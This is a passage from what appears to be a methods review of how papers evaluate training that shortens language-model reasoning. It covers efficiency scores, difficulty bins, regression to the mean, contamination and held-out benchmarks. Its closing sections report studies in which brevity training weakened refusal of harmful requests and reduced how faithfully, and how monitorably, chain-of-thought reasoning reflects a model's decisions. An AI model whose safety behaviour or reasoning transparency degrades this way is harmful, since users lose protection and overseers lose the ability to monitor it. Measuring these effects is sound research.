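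Accuracy per token, OckScore and AES all rank TokenSkip first here. With equal weights in the E3-Score, TokenSkip would score 1.97 and Chain-of-Draft 1.00. A stricter ρ of −2 would also put TokenSkip ahead, by 1.80 to 1.42. Huang and colleagues prove a bound on how much the score can change with ρ, but the bound is loose when accuracy and token count change by very different amounts. For Chain-of-Draft, it allows the score to change by up to 68% when ρ changes by 1.

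The starting accuracy in this example is also below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. The model may often have failed to give a readable answer, in which case the score is rewarding shorter failed responses. The problem also occurs outside multiple choice. On MATH-500, Chain-of-Draft cut the same model's accuracy from 13.0% to 2.8% and still scored 1.02.

Giving accuracy less weight when it starts low makes some sense, because the odds of a correct answer can multiply quickly from a low base. But someone using a model that is usually wrong probably needs accuracy more than short responses.

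### What halving the tokens excuses

For each score, the table shows the lowest accuracy at which halving a model's tokens is not a net loss. For OckScore, the model goes from 8,000 tokens to 4,000. For the Token Economy Score, the shortened model is the baseline and the break-even value is 1.

| Score | Starting at 90% | Starting at 60% | Starting at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy per token | 45.0% | 30.0% | 10.0% |
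| AES | 81.0% | 54.0% | 18.0% |
| E3-Score | 89.5% | 52.9% | 7.7% |
| OckScore | 87.5% | 57.5% | 17.5% |
| Token Economy Score | 88.0% | 58.0% | 18.0% |

A fall in accuracy from 90% to 85% is an improvement by AES but a loss by the E3-Score, while the reverse is true of a fall from 20% to 10%. Researchers who choose a score after seeing their results can often find one that favours their method.

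In some scores, the exchange rate between accuracy and length depends on which models are compared. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) uses the harmonic mean of accuracy and "token efficiency", which runs from 1 for the shortest average length in the comparison to 0 for the longest. Suppose the lengths range from near 0 to 5,000 tokens. A model with 70% accuracy and an average of 4,000 tokens then has an efficiency of 0.2 and a score of 0.31. If the researchers add a model that averages 20,000 tokens, the first model's score rises to 0.75, although the model itself has not changed. The Reasoning Efficiency Gap also depends on which other models the researchers include.

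### What to print beside a score

Papers should report a composite score alongside the accuracy and mean token count behind it, for both the new model and its comparison model, on every test. They should also give the share of responses that finished within the token limit, since a low limit can turn a loss into a gain. Kaiser and colleagues' minimum report covers correctness, truncation and token counts, which standard evaluations already record.

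Readers also need to know the full formula, including its weights and the base of any logarithm, which tokens count, and how the researchers averaged over tests. It helps to state the trade-off in plain terms, such as "halving the tokens offsets a fall in accuracy from 60% to 54%", and to give the weight at which the top two models would swap places. Du and colleagues print accuracy and tokens beside every OckScore, so readers can calculate that GPT-5.5's two settings change order at a weight of 8.7. Luo and colleagues also printed accuracies and lengths beside their scores, which makes the sign error in *O1-Pruner* visible.

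## Results broken down by problem difficulty

An average over several tests can hide a large loss on one of them. When Gao and colleagues trained the distilled 7B model with a 4,000-token limit, its average accuracy was 10.3 points lower than the accuracy-only version's. Most of that loss came from the two AIME tests.

| Test | Questions | Accuracy-only | 4,000-token training limit | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
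| AIME 2024 | 30 | 66.2%, 14,265 tokens | 48.3%, 3,481 | −17.9 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 52.9%, 16,305 tokens | 35.4%, 3,345 | −17.5 |
| AMC 2023 | 40 | 93.9%, 7,260 tokens | 89.1%, 2,109 | −4.8 |
| Minerva | 272 | 44.6%, 7,301 tokens | 43.5%, 1,773 | −1.1 |

Gao and colleagues don't state the question counts, but the decimals of the averages in their appendix fit the counts shown here.

The figure of 10.3 gives each test equal weight, so one AIME question counts as much as nine Minerva questions. If every question counts equally instead, the loss is

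(30 × 17.9 + 30 × 17.5 + 40 × 4.8 + 272 × 1.1) / 372 = 4.2 points.

The loss shrinks because 73% of the questions come from Minerva. Adding an easy test would shrink it further. If the model had also been tested on the 1,319 questions of GSM8K and lost nothing there, the average loss would be 8.3 points with equal weight for each test and 0.9 points with equal weight for each question.

The weighting can even change the sign of a result. Gao and colleagues' REO-RL lowers the 7B model's score by 2.3 points on AIME 2024, 4.2 on AIME 2025 and 0.5 on AMC, but raises it by 0.9 on Minerva. The average falls by 1.5 points if each test counts equally, but rises by 0.1 if each question does. Neither weighting is wrong, but researchers should state which they use and report the separate scores.

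Brevity training does not always do much damage on tests with low scores. The accuracy-only model scores lower on Minerva than on AIME 2025, but brevity training lowers accuracy much less on Minerva. Even a training limit of 1,000 tokens lowered accuracy by only 3.9 points on Minerva, compared with 39.6 on AIME 2024. Most of the model's errors on Minerva are probably caused by something other than too little reasoning, such as missing knowledge.

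### Shorter training limits

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in the paper that introduced Laser, *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping*, trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with a correctness reward and three progressively tighter limits on response length.

| Training limit | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | OlympiadBench | AIME 2024 | Average | Mean tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
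| Starting model | 83.9% | 71.6% | 43.3% | 28.9% | 56.9% | 10,177 |
| 8,192 | 81.8% | 70.9% | 43.9% | 24.8% | 55.3% | 2,915 |
| 6,144 | 80.9% | 66.2% | 42.1% | 20.2% | 52.3% | 2,009 |
| 4,096 | 77.7% | 62.2% | 38.5% | 19.2% | 49.4% | 1,646 |

With a limit of 8,192 tokens, the model uses 71% fewer tokens and loses only 1.6 points on average. It loses 4.1 points on AIME and improves slightly on OlympiadBench. The AIME loss amounts to little more than one question, but it grows at lower limits. The limit affects AIME far more often than MATH-500 because more than 75% of AIME responses exceed 8,192 tokens, compared with 15% of MATH-500 responses.

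Liu and colleagues describe the 9.7-point loss on AIME at 4,096 tokens as by far the largest, and contrast it with a decrease of only 7% on MATH-500. But accuracy on AMC fell by 9.4 points, almost as much. The comparison also mixes units, since the 7% is relative to the starting accuracy. The contrast between AIME and MATH-500 is much stronger in relative terms (34% and 7%) than in percentage points (9.7 and 6.2). Percentage points can understate the loss on hard tests, because a model that starts at 28.9%, as on AIME, has few correct answers to lose.

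### Three ways to sort questions by difficulty

Comparing whole benchmarks, as in both tables above, is the easiest way to break results down by difficulty, and readers can compare the scores with those in other papers. But benchmarks also differ in subject and answer format, and each mixes easy and hard questions. A model could lose accuracy on the hardest MATH-500 problems with little change in its overall score.

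Some benchmarks label each question's difficulty. MATH-500 has five levels, which are the same for every model and aren't affected by random variation in a model's answers. However, people and models can find different questions hard, and a strong model may solve nearly everything even at the top level. The version of AIME that most papers use has no difficulty labels.

Researchers can instead sort questions by how often a model solves them. This works on any test and identifies the questions that are hard for that particular model. It can also show how few questions are likely to be affected by a change in response length. He et al. drew 64 responses per question from Qwen3-8B and found that only 23 of the 500 questions in MATH-500 had solve rates above 25% and up to 75%. If brevity training lowered accuracy on those 23 questions by 20 points, the MATH-500 score would fall by just 0.9 points.

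A measured solve rate is only an estimate, though, and sorting by it can create improvements that never happened.

### Why the hardest bins seem to improve

Suppose a model solves each of 100 questions exactly half the time, and researchers draw eight responses per question. The chance that a question gets at most two correct responses is

(1 + 8 + 28) / 2⁸ = 37/256 = 14.5%.

About 14 of the questions will therefore fall in the bin for solve rates of 25% or less, with an average measured accuracy of 21.6%. On a second test, the same model gets about 50% on them, so accuracy in this bin appears to rise by 28 points although the model hasn't changed. Similarly, about 14 questions fall in the bin for solve rates of 75% or more, where accuracy appears to drop by 28 points.

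This is regression to the mean. Some questions have unusually low scores partly because of bad luck, which doesn't repeat.

The effect is smaller if the bin also contains questions that really are hard. If we add 100 questions that the model solves 10% of the time, about 96 of them will land in the lowest bin. The bin's measured accuracy is then 10.5%, and its accuracy on new responses is 15.2%. If brevity training lowered the bin's true accuracy by 4 points, the results would still show a gain of 0.7 points.

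Researchers can fix this problem by using separate responses for sorting and measuring. For example, they could draw 16 responses per question from the starting model, use eight to assign questions to bins, and use the other eight as the baseline. Some questions would still land in the wrong bin, but the lowest bin's baseline would be 15.2%, so an unchanged model would show no change on average. Yang split the responses this way when comparing starting models with trained ones. Sorting by the solve rate of a model outside the comparison also works.

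Drawing more responses per question also reduces the chance of placing a question in the wrong difficulty group. With 64 responses, a question with a true solve rate of 50% has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of a measured solve rate of 25% or lower, although questions close to a boundary can still be misplaced.

### Questions that a model sometimes solves

He et al. used solve rates to examine where response length matters most. They tested Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on GSM8K and MATH-500, and compared each response's length with the average for correct responses to the same question. On questions solved between 25% and 75% of the time, accuracy was highest near that average and fell for much shorter or longer responses. On easier and harder questions, length made little difference. Gemma and Llama models showed broadly similar patterns, though less clearly in some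 cases.

This result is partly arithmetic, because the same change in odds moves accuracy more when accuracy starts near 50%. If an unsuitable length divides the odds of a correct answer by four, accuracy falls from 50% to 20%, a loss of 30 points. The same change in odds lowers accuracy from 10% to 2.7%, a loss of about 7 points. The flat line for hard questions therefore doesn't prove that length has no effect on them. The result also comes from comparing responses that happened to be long or short, and a response may be long because the model is stuck.

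He and colleagues then trained the models with the linear length penalty and grouped questions from the MATH dataset by how often the starting model solved them. Responses became shorter in every group. Accuracy barely changed on the hardest questions and fell slightly on the easiest. But it rose on many questions that the starting model had solved 25–50% of the time, most clearly for the 4B model. He and colleagues suggest that longer responses often add unnecessary steps that lead the model away from a correct answer.

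Regression to the mean would produce gains in the bins with the lowest accuracy and small losses in those with the highest. The paper's appendices describe 64 responses per question for estimating difficulty and 32 for evaluation, but they don't specify which the comparison used or whether the bins and the baseline were based on separate responses. With that many responses, chance would probably shift a bin's average by only a point or two, too little to explain large gains.

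He and colleagues also trained other models with a reward for longer responses and sorted the questions in the same way, which provides a partial check on whether luck alone produced the gains. If it had, these models should have shown gains too, but their results in the middle bins were a mixture of gains and losses. The check is only partial because rewarding length could have done real harm that cancelled an apparent gain.

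More seriously, this comparison has no accuracy-only control. Elsewhere in the paper, He and colleagues give results by bin for models trained on correctness alone. On MATH-500 questions that the starting 4B model solved 25–50% of the time, the accuracy-only 4B model scores 62.9%, a gain of at least 12.9 points, although the bin seems to hold only about eight questions. The accuracy-only model's MATH-500 responses are also 39% shorter than the starting model's, perhaps because training capped responses at 6,144 tokens. The gains under the length penalty are therefore weak evidence that the penalty itself helped.

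*PACE* (Feng, Wen and colleagues, 2026) applied a uniform length penalty and split MATH-500 at a solve rate of 75%, using 32 responses per question. As training continued, accuracy stayed high on the easier questions but dropped sharply on the harder ones. Regression to the mean can't explain the drop if the paper sorted questions by the starting model's solve rate, because it would have pushed the harder group's accuracy up.

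These results need not conflict, because a mild penalty can remove useless text, while a stronger or longer-applied one can remove reasoning that the model needs. In He and colleagues' experiment, the 1.7B model's response length collapsed after about 35 training steps, and accuracy then fell substantially even among responses that contained a readable answer. A breakdown by difficulty at a single checkpoint can therefore miss a drop in accuracy that appears later.

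Small bins can also make gains look more impressive than they are. CARE, the method proposed by He and colleagues, rewards longer or shorter responses to a question depending on which have been more accurate. They compare it with accuracy-only training in bins set by the starting model, which avoids favouring either method. On HMMT 2026, a high-school mathematics contest, CARE raises the 4B model's accuracy in one bin from 56.25% to 81.25%. These percentages are consistent with a bin containing a single question, on which the number of correct responses rose from 18 to 26 out of 32. The table should therefore include the number of questions in each bin.

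### Do difficulty-scaled penalties protect hard problems?

Several methods weaken the length penalty on hard problems to try to avoid losing accuracy on them. The best evidence would compare their accuracy on hard problems with that of both a uniform penalty and accuracy-only training. Few of the published results include this comparison.

**Adaptive Length Penalty.** In *Just Enough Thinking*, Xiang, Blagden and colleagues (2025) multiply the length penalty by the question's solve rate during training. A question solved in all 16 attempts gets 16 times the penalty of one solved only once. They trained DeepScaleR-1.5B this way and report higher accuracy on the hardest problems than with uniform penalties.

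Accuracy results are reported by benchmark. Accuracy falls from 81% to 80% on MATH-500, but rises from 47% to 51% on OlympiadBench and from 22% to 24% on AIME 2024 and 2025 combined. However, responses were limited to only 4,096 tokens, and the starting model's AIME responses averaged 3,906. Most of those responses probably hit the limit, so the AIME gain could come entirely from more responses finishing within it.

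Xiang and colleagues break down token use by difficulty, but not accuracy. Their trained model uses 5.35 times as many tokens on the hardest 30% of problems as on the easiest 30%, compared with 2.41 times for the starting model. This ratio is weak evidence that hard problems are protected, since it can rise because easy responses get shorter. A model trained with Arora and Zanette's penalty, which doesn't scale with difficulty, reaches a ratio of 4.57. Difficulty is also defined by each model's own solve rate, so the models are not compared on the same problems.

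He and colleagues retrained the Adaptive Length Penalty alongside an accuracy-only control and tested both with a 16,384-token limit. The table gives average accuracy over three rounds of testing on three hard contests, AIME 2025, AIME 2026 and HMMT 2026. The last column compares token use in the main results, which also include MATH-500.

| Model | Accuracy-only | Adaptive Length Penalty | Change in tokens |
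|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 26.3% | 27.5% | +9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 44.3% | 43.6% | −5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.7% | 47.6% | −1% |

The penalty does not consistently reduce accuracy on hard contests here, but it also saves very few tokens, so these results are only a weak test of whether it protects accuracy on hard problems. DAST, another method that adapts to difficulty, did much worse in the same experiments. The 4B model trained with DAST scored 32.5% on AIME 2025, compared with 48.9% for accuracy-only training, and used 50% more tokens. This may be partly due to how He and colleagues implemented DAST.

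**Powered Length Penalty.** Ling, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard*, use length itself as a sign of difficulty. A wrong response earns 0, and a correct response of L tokens earns

r = 1 + α/√L.

With α = 4, a correct response of 300 tokens receives a reward 0.068 higher than one of 600, while one of 7,000 tokens receives a reward only 0.008 higher than one of 10,000. The reward therefore gives almost no incentive to shorten long responses. However, Ling and colleagues trained only on GSM8K, with a limit of 2,000 tokens, so training included no problems that needed long reasoning.

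Their headline results for the distilled 7B model use α = 4. An appendix gives the other settings.

| α | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 92.6%, 1,629 tokens | 92.4%, 4,141 | 54.7%, 12,816 |
| 4 | 90.1%, 218 tokens | 91.3%, 1,906 | 55.7%, 9,058 |
| 8 | 91.9%, 139 tokens | 88.5%, 1,362 | 50.7%, 9,618 |
| 10 | 87.6%, 133 tokens | 78.9%, 816 | 42.3%, 7,242 |

The claim that the formula protects hard problems holds only while the penalty is weak enough. At α = 4, the model keeps its accuracy on AIME and loses 2.5 points on GSM8K. At α = 8, the pattern reverses, and it loses 0.7 points on GSM8K and 4.0 on AIME. At α = 10, accuracy falls by more than 12 points on both MATH-500 and AIME.

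Ling and colleagues' headline row for the 1.5B model combines scores from two settings, and no single setting in their appendix achieves all of them. The GSM8K and AIME scores match α = 5, but the MATH-500 score of 85.1%, which is 2.2 points above the starting model, matches α = 2. With α = 5, the model scores 81.9% on MATH-500, a point below the starting model.

In PACE, Feng and colleagues scale their penalty by solve rate and also protect the opening of each response early in training. Their main table reports results by benchmark. On AIME 2024, the distilled 7B model's accuracy is unchanged at 52.7% with 55% fewer tokens. The table has no accuracy-only row.

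In the cleanest comparison, *Apriel-Reasoner* (Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2026) trained a 15-billion-parameter model twice with the same data and algorithm, changing only the length penalty. Both versions penalise responses that come close to the training limit of 16,000 tokens. The difficulty-aware version multiplies the penalty on correct responses by the question's solve rate. The test limit was 32,000 tokens.

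| Test | Starting model | Fixed penalty | Difficulty-aware penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 73.3%, 16,600 tokens | 71.7%, 11,100 | 78.3%, 11,300 |
| GPQA | 68.8%, 10,500 tokens | 68.9%, 4,500 | 69.8%, 5,800 |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 76.4%, 3,500 tokens | 75.6%, 1,500 | 77.3%, 1,900 |
| LiveCodeBench | 61.4%, 14,900 tokens | 67.7%, 7,000 | 70.8%, 7,400 |

The difficulty-aware version is more accurate on all four tests. Its largest lead is on AIME, where it scores 6.6 points higher with only 2% more tokens. This suggests that scaling the penalty by difficulty helps on a hard test, but the lead amounts to only two questions. There is also no accuracy-only control to show whether the penalty still lowers accuracy.

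Pardinas and colleagues also break down the AIME results by difficulty. On the hardest problems, the difficulty-aware version writes longer responses and raises accuracy from 10% to 22%. They sorted the problems by the fixed-penalty model's solve rate, so if the same responses also supplied the 10% baseline, regression to the mean would exaggerate the gain. The two middle bins together hold only five problems, and the overall accuracy implies that the hardest bin holds about five or six, so a 12-point gain there amounts to less than one extra problem solved.

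Pardinas and colleagues had already collected enough data to avoid the bias. They trained each version with two random seeds and drew ten responses per problem from each resulting model. They could have sorted the problems using the responses from one fixed-penalty model and measured the baseline with those from the other.

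## Held-out benchmarks and other domains

Sorting questions by difficulty reveals a loss only if the questions require reasoning in the first place. A model that has seen a question before, or can answer it from general knowledge, may still get it right after brevity training has weakened its reasoning. Researchers can guard against this with held-out benchmarks, meaning test sets whose questions they did not use for training or tuning. What such a test can detect depends on what is new about it:

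- **New questions of the same kind.** Researchers might train on AIME problems up to 2023 and test on AIME 2024. A good score then shows that the model learned more than the answers to its training problems. But it may have read the 2024 problems earlier, in the web text that its original developers used for pretraining.
- **Questions published after the model's training data.** The model can't have memorised these, so they can expose scores that depended on memory.
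- **Questions from another subject.** After training on mathematics, researchers can test the model on code, science or logic. This can reveal damage to skills that the training didn't practise.

A test in another subject may still be old. LogiQA dates from 2020, so a recent model may well have read its questions.

A new test also stops being reliably held out once models can train on it. AIME 2025 took place on 6 and 12 February 2025, according to *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents. It was new to the models of early 2025, but models released in 2026 may have trained on it. *USA* also uses 33 problems from the February 2026 round of HMMT, leaving out those that ask for a proof. LiveCodeBench dates every problem, which makes it easier to test a model only on problems newer than its training data. Its sixth release has 1,055 problems from May 2023 to April 2025, according to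 *SOD* (2026).

### When a model remembers the answer

Test questions that leak into a model's training data contaminate the benchmark. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes this from a milder problem, task contamination, where the model was trained on the benchmark's training examples but not its test questions. A model trained on 10,000 problems in the style of GSM8K may solve the next one by following a familiar pattern, with little of the reasoning the test is meant to measure.

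Contamination usually worries researchers because it inflates scores. In research on brevity it also hides losses, because a model that half remembers an answer needs little reasoning to reach it. Suppose a model has memorised 40% of a benchmark and gets 95% of those questions right however briefly it reasons. On the other 60%, brevity training lowers its accuracy from 50% to 40%. The benchmark score falls from 68% to 62%, so a ten-point loss on unfamiliar questions looks like a six-point loss. If m is the share of memorised questions and accuracy on them doesn't change,

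measured loss = (1 − m) × loss on unfamiliar questions.

Comparing the shortened model with its starting model doesn't remove this error, because both have memorised the same questions.

There is good reason to suspect contamination in MATH-500 in particular. Several groups had reported that reinforcement learning improved mathematics scores even when the rewards were random or wrong. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) points out that these gains appeared mostly in Qwen2.5 models on MATH-500, AMC and AIME, and seldom in Llama models. It found that pretraining on web text had left Qwen2.5 open to contamination on widely used benchmarks. The paper provides a clean alternative, RandomCalculation, which generates new arithmetic problems of any length and difficulty. Many brevity experiments use DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B and 7B models, which are built on Qwen2.5, so a stable MATH-500 score from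 one of these models is weak evidence that its reasoning is intact.

Researchers can also check a benchmark for contamination before using it. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes a method called CoDeC, which puts other examples from the same dataset in the prompt and measures whether the model becomes more or less confident about the sample being tested. Extra examples usually raise confidence on unfamiliar data, but lower it on memorised data because they disrupt recall. The contamination score is the share of samples on which confidence falls. The method needs the model's token probabilities, which developers of closed models often withhold.

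Comparing old and new questions is simpler, but the results can be hard to interpret. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) tested a model with a July 2024 training cutoff and set no limit on response length. The paper defines a response as converged if the model concludes its reasoning.

| | AIME 1983–2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 58.5% | 36.7% |
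| Responses that converged | 62.0% | 36.7% |
| Accuracy when converged | 90.3% | 100% |
| Accuracy when not converged | 6.6% | 0% |

The paper attributes the lower accuracy on AIME 2025 to fewer responses converging, probably because the problems are harder or less familiar. It reports signs of memorised answers only in the 6.6%, which adds about 2.5 points to the score on the older exams. But memory could also help a model reach a conclusion, so contamination may partly explain the higher convergence rate on old problems. The 100% figure is based on only 11 problems.

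### AIME 2024 and AIME 2025

Gao and colleagues tested their models on both exams. When they trained one of them, Qwen3-8B, with an 8,000-token limit, its accuracy fell by 3.4 points (about one question) on AIME 2024 and by 15.8 points (nearly five questions) on AIME 2025. Contamination could explain the difference, because Alibaba released Qwen3 in April 2025, when the 2024 exam had been online for over a year and the 2025 exam for less than three months.

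The table shows the change in accuracy for this model and some others. The baseline is the accuracy-only version for the distilled models and the starting point for the Qwen3 models.

| Model | Training limit | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8,000 | −3.4 | −15.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4,000 | −12.8 | −21.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 8,000 | −8.0 | −10.5 |
| Distilled 7B | 4,000 | −17.9 | −17.5 |
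| Distilled 1.5B | 4,000 | −10.8 | −2.1 |

DeepSeek released the distilled models in January 2025, so their original training can't have included AIME 2025. They lose about as much accuracy on AIME 2025 as on AIME 2024, or less, whereas Qwen3-8B loses more on AIME 2025. If memorization were limiting the distilled models' losses on AIME 2024, they should also lose more on the newer exam. Their results therefore count against contamination as a general explanation, although Qwen3 may have seen more of the 2024 exam than the distilled models did.

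Difficulty is another possible explanation. Before brevity training, Qwen3-8B scored 75.1% on AIME 2024 with 15,221 tokens and 67.2% on AIME 2025 with 17,683. A short training limit should reduce accuracy more on questions that need longer reasoning. But the 2025 exam is also harder for the distilled models, and they show no extra loss in percentage points. For the 1.5B model, this may be because its accuracy-only version solved only 28.2% of AIME 2025 and so had little accuracy to lose.

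Chance could also play a part. With 32 responses per question, random variation in the responses is unlikely to produce a 12-point difference between the exams, but one unusual training run might. However, in *Correct, Concise and Complete*, a study from Amazon, Rakotonirina, Pang and colleagues found the same pattern in Qwen3-8B with different training runs. They trained the model in nine ways and drew 64 responses per AIME question. Relative to the starting model, all nine versions did worse on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024. The version trained with a limit of 8,000 tokens and then 4,000 lost 4.3 points of accuracy on the 2024 exam and 13.0 on the 2025 exam.

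That makes a training fluke implausible. But both studies used the same model and the same 60 questions, so they can't separate contamination from difficulty or from chance differences between the two sets of 30 questions. A better test would compare 2024 and 2025 questions that the starting model solves equally often and at similar length. Whatever the cause, AIME 2025 is the better guide to how the shortened Qwen3-8B would do on new, hard problems. Testing only on AIME 2024 would have missed most of the loss, and testing only on MATH-500 would have missed nearly all of it, since the Amazon model lost 13.0 points on AIME 2025 but only 0.2 on MATH-500.

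### Training on mathematics, testing elsewhere

Most brevity training uses mathematics problems, but the trained models also write shorter responses in other subjects. In *The Art of Efficient Reasoning*, Wu and colleagues trained only on mathematics, yet responses to LiveCodeBench's programming problems got shorter in much the same way. They also tested two 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 models on private benchmarks from ten domains.

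| Model | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | Ten private domains | 25.2%, 5,622 tokens | 24.9%, 3,735 |
| Thinking | Ten private domains | 30.7%, 9,285 tokens | 30.0%, 8,077 |
| Thinking | AIME 2025 | 84.2%, 17,300 tokens | 86.3%, 14,800 |

The average losses on the private tests are small, but the thinking model lost accuracy in eight of the ten domains while gaining two points on AIME 2025. With only the AIME result, there would have appeared to be no trade-off. Private questions are less likely to have leaked, but outsiders can't check the results, and Wu and colleagues identify the domains only by number. One entry gives the thinking model a mean@4 of 25.5% and a pass@4 of 21.2%. Pass@4 can't be lower than mean@4 on the same responses, so the entry must be wrong or use a different count.

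A test in another subject can also miss a large loss of accuracy in mathematics. *EffiReason-Bench*, by Huang and colleagues, who proposed the E3-Score, compared methods on two mathematics tests, a commonsense test and a logic test. These are its results for Qwen2.5-7B with O1-Pruner's length reward and with TokenSkip's token pruning.

| Test | Starting model | O1-Pruner | TokenSkip |
|---|---|---|---|
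| MATH-500 | 75.0%, 579 tokens | 59.2%, 455 | 40.8%, 314 |
| GSM8K | 90.6%, 293 tokens | 79.2%, 206 | 88.6%, 215 |
| CommonsenseQA | 80.0%, 286 tokens | 78.7%, 118 | 79.3%, 210 |
| LogiQA | 51.9%, 472 tokens | 51.9%, 417 | 51.6%, 365 |

TokenSkip lowers this model's score by 34.2 points on MATH-500 and by at most 2 points on any other test. The 14B and 32B models lose 34.8 and 37.0 points on MATH-500, while both gain slightly on CommonsenseQA and LogiQA. The effect also depends on the model family. TokenSkip raises LLaMA 8B's MATH-500 score from 33.2% to 46.0%, though part of that gain may come from learning the answer format.

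CommonsenseQA was very unlikely to reveal a loss of reasoning, because the model barely needs to reason to answer it. When Huang and colleagues used the terse Chain-of-Draft prompt, Qwen2.5-7B's score on CommonsenseQA rose to 82.5% with an average of under 8 tokens. The same prompt lowered its MATH-500 score to 14.8%. LogiQA has a similar weakness, since the model still scored 49.8% with 27 tokens. Before relying on a test from another domain, researchers should check that the starting model scores lower on it without reasoning.

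The Amazon study used a wider set of tests. Rakotonirina and colleagues trained on 13,000 mathematics problems with an adaptive penalty, which applies only to text written after a response first states the correct answer. If T is the total length of a correct response and F is the length up to that point, the penalty is (T − F)/T. The penalty is therefore small when a model finds the answer late in a long response, and larger when it keeps rechecking the answer. The results below are for a version of Qwen3-8B that was first trained on responses without the usual closing summary.

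| Test | Starting model | With the adaptive penalty | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 93.6%, 4,837 tokens | 93.8%, 2,403 | +0.2 |
| AIME 2024 | 75.5%, 14,191 tokens | 73.2%, 9,583 | −2.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 68.5%, 17,402 tokens | 62.4%, 11,965 | −6.1 |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.5%, 7,284 tokens | 58.5%, 4,931 | +3.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 83.5%, 1,130 tokens | 84.2%, 620 | +0.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 73.1%, 10,261 tokens | 71.3%, 9,416 | −1.8 |
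| LongBench v2 (long documents) | 39.7%, 2,980 tokens | 37.6%, 2,559 | −2.1 |

On average, accuracy falls by 1.2 points and length by 29%. The trade-off is worse for code and long documents, where accuracy falls by about 2 points and length by only 8% and 14%, respectively. Rakotonirina and colleagues suggest that training only on fairly short mathematics problems may hurt performance on tasks with long inputs. But the largest accuracy loss is on the newest mathematics test, so testing in other subjects does not replace testing on new questions.

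Their summary score does not show that loss. To compute it, they plot the share of responses that are both correct and shorter than t tokens, then divide the area under this curve from t = 0 to the starting model's mean length by that length. If the mean is 10,000 tokens, a correct response of 2,000 tokens adds 0.8, one of 8,000 adds 0.2, and one of 12,000 adds nothing. A model could therefore stop solving every question that needs a response longer than this mean without lowering its score. On AIME 2025, the score rises from 75.8 to 80.0 while accuracy falls by 6.1 points.

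The scores are also inconsistent with this formula, under which a score can't exceed accuracy. The starting model scores 75.8 on AIME 2025 with 68.5% accuracy, and 94.3 on LiveCodeBench with 73.1% accuracy. Either the calculation included a step that the formula leaves out, or the scores contain an error.

### Safety and other languages

A model can keep its accuracy in every subject and still become worse in ways that matter to users. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, for example, and further training for brevity could weaken that behaviour. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, compared shortened models with their starting models on four tests:

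- **HarmBench** makes 400 harmful requests, and the score is the share of responses that an automated judge considers safe.
- **AgentHarm** gives the model harmful tasks that require several steps and tools, so a lower completion rate is better.
- **MMLU-ProX** tests knowledge and reasoning in 29 languages.
- **FaithEval** asks questions that the supplied text can't answer, and the model should admit this.

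The results for Qwen3-8B include L1's token-budget training and a prompt that only adds the words "Be concise."

| Version | HarmBench | AgentHarm (lower is better) | MMLU-ProX | FaithEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 68.8% | 55.5% | 65.9% | 75.8% |
| L1 (exact budget) | 58.8% | 61.7% | 68.2% | 79.0% |
| "Be concise" prompt | 63.0% | 52.0% | 69.0% | 73.4% |
| TokenSkip | 65.3% | 54.3% | 60.3% | 75.0% |
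| Preference training | 65.0% | 55.4% | 65.6% | 75.0% |

L1 produced about 40 more unsafe responses to the 400 HarmBench requests, while its multilingual accuracy rose by 2.3 points. TokenSkip lost 5.6 points on the multilingual test. The effects also vary by model. On DeepScaleR-1.5B, L1 hardly changed the HarmBench score but lowered FaithEval from 51.0% to 34.6%. The judge agreed with human reviewers on 463 of 513 sampled responses, so it seems reliable enough for a ten-point difference to be meaningful.

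It is less clear that brevity caused the damage. Zeng and colleagues cite earlier research in which even harmless extra training weakened a model's safety behaviour, and they had no accuracy-only control to separate that effect from the effect of L1's length reward. The "Be concise" prompt lowered the HarmBench score by 5.8 points, but shorter reasoning can't explain that drop because the prompt lengthened HarmBench responses from 682 to 880 tokens.

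The preference-trained version is meant to show that the damage is avoidable. Zeng and colleagues trained it on pairs of responses in which the better response was also shorter. It lost 3.8 points on HarmBench and less than a point on the other tests. However, it cut reasoning by only 19.3% on GSM8K and MATH-500, and lengthened it by 4.5% on AIME 2024 and 6.7% on AIME 2025, so it doesn't show that a model can use half as many reasoning tokens and stay as safe.

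### Can people still rely on the reasoning?

People also read a model's chain of thought to understand its decisions and catch unwanted influences on them. Shorter reasoning could leave out what they need. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained three models on about 2,200 competition problems. They used three length rewards: a cut-off, the group-relative reward from Kimi-1.5, and L1, which they tested with three token budgets. This gave 15 combinations of model and reward setting to compare with the starting models.

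They measured faithfulness by how well the reasoning helps another model predict what the first will do. The predictor sees a question and the model's answer, then guesses its answer to a related question, such as one about a similar patient. If the predictor's accuracy is a without the reasoning and b with it, then

faithfulness = (b − a) / (1 − a).

For Olmo3-7B, an open model, the reasoning raised the predictor's accuracy from 64.2% to 77.9%, which is 38.4% of the possible improvement. Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of the 15 combinations. The table gives MATH-500 accuracy first and faithfulness second.

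| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Olmo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 89%, 32.7% | 92%, 29.8% | 92%, 38.4% |
| Cut-off | 93%, 29.0% | 91%, 29.6% | 93%, 38.5% |
| Group-relative reward | 90%, 23.0% | 91%, 33.1% | 90%, 29.7% |
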